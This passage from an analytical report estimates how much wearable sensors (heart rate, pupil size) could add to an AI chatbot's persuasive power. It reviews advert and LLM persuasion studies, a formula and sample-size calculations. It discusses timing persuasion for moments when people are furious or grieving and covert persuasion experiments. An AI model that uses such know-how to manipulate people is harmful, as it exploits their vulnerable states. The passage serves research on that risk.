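No published study has measured S for persuasive messages in general, but several have measured how much messages differ from one another. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every test that one company, Swayable, ran on candidates' video adverts for American campaigns in 2018 and 2020. The tests covered 617 adverts and more than 500,000 people. Because the campaigns could not hold back disappointing results, the archive avoids publication bias.

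Some of the variation between measured effects is due to chance, since each test uses a limited number of people. Hewitt and colleagues subtracted this chance variation to estimate how much the true effects differ.

| Elections | Average effect on vote choice (0 to 100 scale) | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 |
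| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The article's text gives the first standard deviation as 1.5, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects that figure. In all three sets, the standard deviation is roughly half the average effect.

In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people and measured how much the effects varied between adverts and between viewers. Effects on how favourably people rated the candidates on a five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.07 across experiments, or about 1.8 points out of 100. When they split viewers by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state, the standard deviation was 0.15, or 3.8 points. For vote intention, it was 2 percentage points with or without the split. They concluded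 that an advert's effectiveness "does not vary greatly from person to person". The evidence for uniformity is a little weaker than the paper first suggested, because *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the p-value of one test for differences in vote choice between groups from 0.96 to 0.096.

These figures mostly reflect general message quality and differences between kinds of people, which a persuader can learn without a sensor, but they are still useful for comparison. The AI messages that Argyle and colleagues tested moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and half of that is 1.3 to 2. Setting S at 2 therefore assumes that a listener's passing state matters about as much as all the differences in quality between messages.

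In the smoking experiment that put people into three moods, differences in how mood changed the ratings of the 30 messages imply a much smaller S of about 0.8 points out of 100, some of which is noise. The same messages differed in general quality by about 5 points. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012) also suggests that passing states matter less than lasting differences. In two experiments, people responded so differently to influence strategies that a strategy that worked on average had a negative estimated effect on many of them. The pattern held over three sessions a week apart, and the interaction between strategy and mood could not explain it.

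A sensor also adds less when drafts differ in quality, because a draft that is clearly better than the others remains the best choice in most states. If the chatbot knows the general quality of its drafts, and quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as S, the sensor's contribution in the worked example falls from 0.14 points to 0.04. With the spreads from the smoking experiment, it falls to about 0.003. A language model can avoid part of this loss by writing drafts of about equal quality, but then it gives up the larger gain from finding a better message for everyone.

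*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) reports a much larger gain from matching. Six days before the 2020 American election, about 1,400 people each saw one of five adverts attacking Joe Biden, chosen at random. A model learned from their answers which advert suited which kind of person, then chose one for each of 845 others. Among people without a party who had not yet voted, the chosen adverts raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and lowered the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points.

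With five adverts and perfect predictions, the formula produces the first of those gains only if the standard deviation is at least 7.5 points. That is several times what the bigger advert studies found, although the units differ because this study counted people rather than measuring how far each one moved. The result comes from only 586 people, and the targeted adverts had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole. In a group of that size, a difference of less than roughly 7 points would not have been statistically significant, so any significant estimate was bound to be large. The model used age, party and other fixed traits, so even if the gain is real, a persuader could get it without a sensor.

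### How well a system could predict the best message

Predicting which message will work is difficult even for an average audience. Assistants working with Hewitt and colleagues coded each advert for its tone, messenger, use of facts, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, and other features that campaigners and academics consider important. Only one of 39 possible patterns held across elections. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier adverts did more to improve how favourably people saw the candidate, but pushiness had no such consistent relationship with vote choice.

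Language models may do better than the 0.3 correlation in the worked example. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects. But those are average effects across very different experiments, where some treatments are plainly stronger than others, and ranking five competent arguments for the same listener is harder.

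The reply-picking method that Hackenburg and colleagues tested provides a way to estimate the sensor's contribution without choosing values for K and S. Picking replies based on the words alone gained 0.6 points for commercial models and 2.3 for open-source ones. In the formula, those gains are c × S × R0, so adding a sensor with independent information multiplies them by R1/R0. If the sensor is two thirds as informative as the words, as in the worked example, it adds 20%, or 0.12 points for commercial models and 0.46 for open-source ones. If it is as informative as the words, it adds 41%, or 0.25 and 0.95 points. These figures are rough because part of the gain came from replies that were better for everyone, and a sensor cannot add to that part.

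### Changing the inputs

The table changes the worked example in one respect at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Change | Added advantage in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| S is 0.8, as the smoking experiment suggests | 0.06 |
| S is 5 | 0.35 |
| 2 drafts instead of 5 | 0.07 |
| 100 drafts | 0.30 |
| The sensor alone has a correlation of 0.1 | 0.04 |
| The sensor alone has a correlation of 0.4 | 0.47 |
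| Words already give a correlation of 0.6 | 0.08 |
| The sensor's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with those from the words | 0.01 |
| S is 5, with 100 drafts and a sensor correlation of 0.4 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a listener whose words reveal nothing | 5.0 |

Doubling the sensor's correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 more than triples the advantage, because the correlations for the sensor and the words are squared before they are added. Extra drafts help much less. Going from 5 to 100 only doubles the advantage, and a hundred drafts from one language model may be so similar that they amount to a few distinct options.

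Overlap between the sensor data and the conversation reduces the advantage most. In the worked example, the sensor adds nothing once its predictions have a correlation of about 0.67 with those made from the words, because everything it shows about the best message is already in the conversation.

Only the last two rows, which assume nearly ideal conditions for the persuader, show an advantage large enough for most people to notice. Even 5 points is less than a good text chatbot achieves in a single conversation without a sensor, and it requires a listener who says nothing useful to the persuader.

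### Strong emotion and long acquaintance

The formula treats S as a constant, but it probably rises sharply in people who are furious, frightened or grieving. Wearables also detect strong states more reliably than mild ones. If S were 6 points in these states and the sensor's correlation were 0.5, the sensor would add about 2 points. If one conversation in ten involved someone in such a state and the sensor added nothing in the others, the average gain would be 0.2 points. A company that waited for these moments would gain more than the average suggests, and it would reach people when they were least able to defend themselves. The tax experiment with sad and angry students supports the idea that matching matters more for specific emotions, but nobody has measured S in people in such extreme states, and ethics committees would be reluctant to approve a study that did.

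A system that talks to the same person for months could learn which messages work on them in which state, which would raise R1 without any general theory of emotion. *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* and *Person-Specific Media Effects* both give reason to expect large differences between individuals. The second followed people over time and found striking differences in how social media use affected their well-being. Questionnaires are a poor substitute for this learning. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion was only weakly related to whether an AI persuaded people. The clearest link was with enjoying careful thought. People one standard deviation higher on that trait were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. Expertise in the subject gave no reliable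 protection.

This kind of learning needs a lot of data. Suppose each observation of how far a message moved someone is off by about 10 points, because people's answers drift and other things happen to them, while the real state-dependent differences are 2 points. After 25 observations of one kind of message in one state, the remaining error is 2 points, as large as the differences themselves, and the correlation between estimate and truth is 0.71. Five kinds of message and two states make ten combinations, so the system needs about 250 observations to reach that accuracy, which takes more than eight months at one a day.

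The system must also identify the person's state correctly. If it had learned the pattern that well but used a wristband that identified the state correctly only 70% of the time, the sensor's correlation would be 0.71 × 0.4, or 0.28, and it would add about 0.26 points to the 0.3 from words. Months of learning therefore help mainly if they also make the sensor better at identifying that one person's state. A reminder app that makes the same request every day could collect 250 observations, but a political persuader usually could not.

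### Many exposures

A gain of 0.14 points might matter if it came every day. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If effects faded at a steady rate and otherwise added up, weekly gains of 0.14 points would level off at a total of about 0.7 points, and daily gains at about 4.7.

By the same arithmetic, if an ordinary conversation moved people by 10 points, the effect of repeating it daily would level off at over 300 points on a scale that ends at 100. Later conversations must therefore have much less effect than the first, whether or not the chatbot has a sensor.

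Field evidence is consistent with this. In the eight-week covert persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chats offered more openings for the argument were no more persuaded than the rest. The effects were larger among the heaviest users and people who trusted the service, though most differences between subgroups could have been due to chance.

*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) gives evidence about persuasion over longer relationships. This field experiment, run during the 2024 American elections, assigned people to particular social media creators and used quizzes to encourage some of them to keep up with the content. Among creators of the same type, which one a person got made no detectable difference to their political preferences. People who found their creator interesting, informative and trustworthy were persuaded more, but they gave those ratings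 after watching, so being persuaded may have improved the ratings. If seeing a creator this way does make people easier to persuade, a system that used body signals to hold someone's interest over months might persuade them more than one that used the signals to pick arguments. The formula does not include this effect, and no experiment has tested it.

### Buying and time spent

The effect may be larger for impulse purchases than for opinions about policy. An impulse purchase takes seconds, and the buyer's hunger, boredom or excitement may matter more than any argument. Sales are also easier to learn from than votes. David Rand, who worked on the microtargeting study with Tappin, told MIT News that Facebook can see whether someone bought a product and use that to keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns how a person voted.

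Hewitt and colleagues cite two studies that measured behaviour. In the first, 22 messages promoting flu vaccination all had positive effects of 1 to 3 percentage points. In the second, which covered 4,964 experiments on website design, the standard deviation of the effects was 0.043 standard units. On a page where 5% of visitors buy, a design one standard deviation above average would raise that share to about 5.9%.

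If state-dependent effects on buying varied that much, a generous assumption, the sensor in the worked example would raise the purchase rate from 5% to about 5.07%, or 1.3% more sales. A large retailer would pay for that gain, though shoppers wouldn't notice it. The gaze experiments found larger shifts, but they used gaze to time the decision, not to choose a message.

A sensor also adds less when the system already gets good feedback. A video app can detect within seconds whether someone has swiped away, so its predictions from behaviour are probably much better than a chatbot's predictions from a conversation about a tax. When R0 is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the sensor's advantage falls by almost half. Sensors would be most useful for decisions that a person makes once and quickly, with little prior behaviour to go on. No published experiment has tested AI content that responds to body signals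 on purchases of that kind.

### The chatbot experiment against the formula

Wei and colleagues estimate a far larger advantage than any of the estimates above. The extra movement of 0.57 steps comes to 9.5 points out of 100, with an interval from 1 to 18.

With five drafts and R0 = 0.3, a system that read the listener's state perfectly would need an S of nearly 12 points to produce 9.5 points. The sensor in the worked example would need an S of 135, which is wider than the scale. Either the formula leaves out something important or the estimate doesn't measure the sensor's contribution.

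The formula describes one choice, but a conversation contains several. The 96 conversations in the experiment contained 622 chatbot turns, or about 6.5 each. If the sensor added 0.14 points at every turn and the gains accumulated in full, the total would be 0.9 points, close to the bottom of the interval. But a conversation that moves someone by 10 points over 6.5 turns moves them by only 1.5 points per turn, so an S of 2 at each turn would mean that the listener's passing state mattered more than the reply itself. The formula also ignores any effect a reading might have besides helping to choose a reply, such as making the listener feel understood. Hidden adaptation might work partly that way, although AI's persuasive advantage over skilled humans has not come from making people feel understood.

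Imprecision is a bigger problem for this estimate. The estimate's interval implies a standard error of about 4.3 points, so an experiment with this precision would need to find a difference of at least 8.4 points to reach statistical significance. If the true advantage were 1 point, every significant positive result from such an experiment would exaggerate it more than eightfold. An advantage of 0.14 points is also almost as compatible with the data as the interval's lower bound.

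How much the experiment should change someone's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand and how sure they were. Someone who expected an advantage of about 0.14 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, should raise their estimate to about 0.6. If their standard deviation was 3 points, they should raise it to about 3.2. Neither estimate is near the measured 9.5, because 24 people provide so little information.

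This calculation also attributes the whole estimate to the sensor. The instructions and the change in reply style that came with the readings could add several points by themselves, given how much changing the prompt affects the persuasiveness of other chatbots. The estimate may therefore be roughly right for the readings, instructions and reply style combined, but far too high for the heart rate and pupil readings alone. That is more likely than an error in the formula large enough to explain a nearly seventyfold gap. Still, an advantage of 1 or 2 points would not be shocking if the listener's state matters more than mood experiments suggest.

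### How many people a decisive experiment would need

An experiment that randomly assigns people to a chatbot with real readings or to one with sham readings needs enough people for the true difference to stand out from chance. For the usual standards, a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's final opinions, and d is the difference to detect. On a 100-point scale, SD is often about 25, so detecting a half-point difference takes about 39,000 people per group.

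Asking people for their opinion before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed, because most of the variation in final opinions was there at the start. If opinions before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − r².

| Added advantage to detect | Final opinion only | Prior opinion measured, r = 0.8 | Prior opinion measured, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
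| 9.5 points | 110 per group | 40 | 21 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 880 | 470 |
| 0.5 points | 39,000 | 14,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.14 points | 500,000 | 180,000 | 95,000 |

Having each person talk to both versions, as in Adelaide, reduces the number of participants needed. But at the precision Wei and colleagues achieved, detecting a half-point advantage would still take about 14,000 people with four conversations each.

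Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their text experiments, so samples of that size are possible in principle. Recruiting that many people with working sensors would be harder. Only a company that already has millions of users wearing its devices could detect an effect of 0.14 points, and it could run the test without publishing it.

Checking for a large advantage, by contrast, takes relatively few participants. With 500 people in each group and a correlation of r = 0.8 between prior and final opinions, the margin of error would be about 1.9 points. If real readings did no better than sham ones in an experiment of that size, the result would rule out an advantage anywhere near 9.5 points. A few laboratories with ordinary headsets could run the experiment together.
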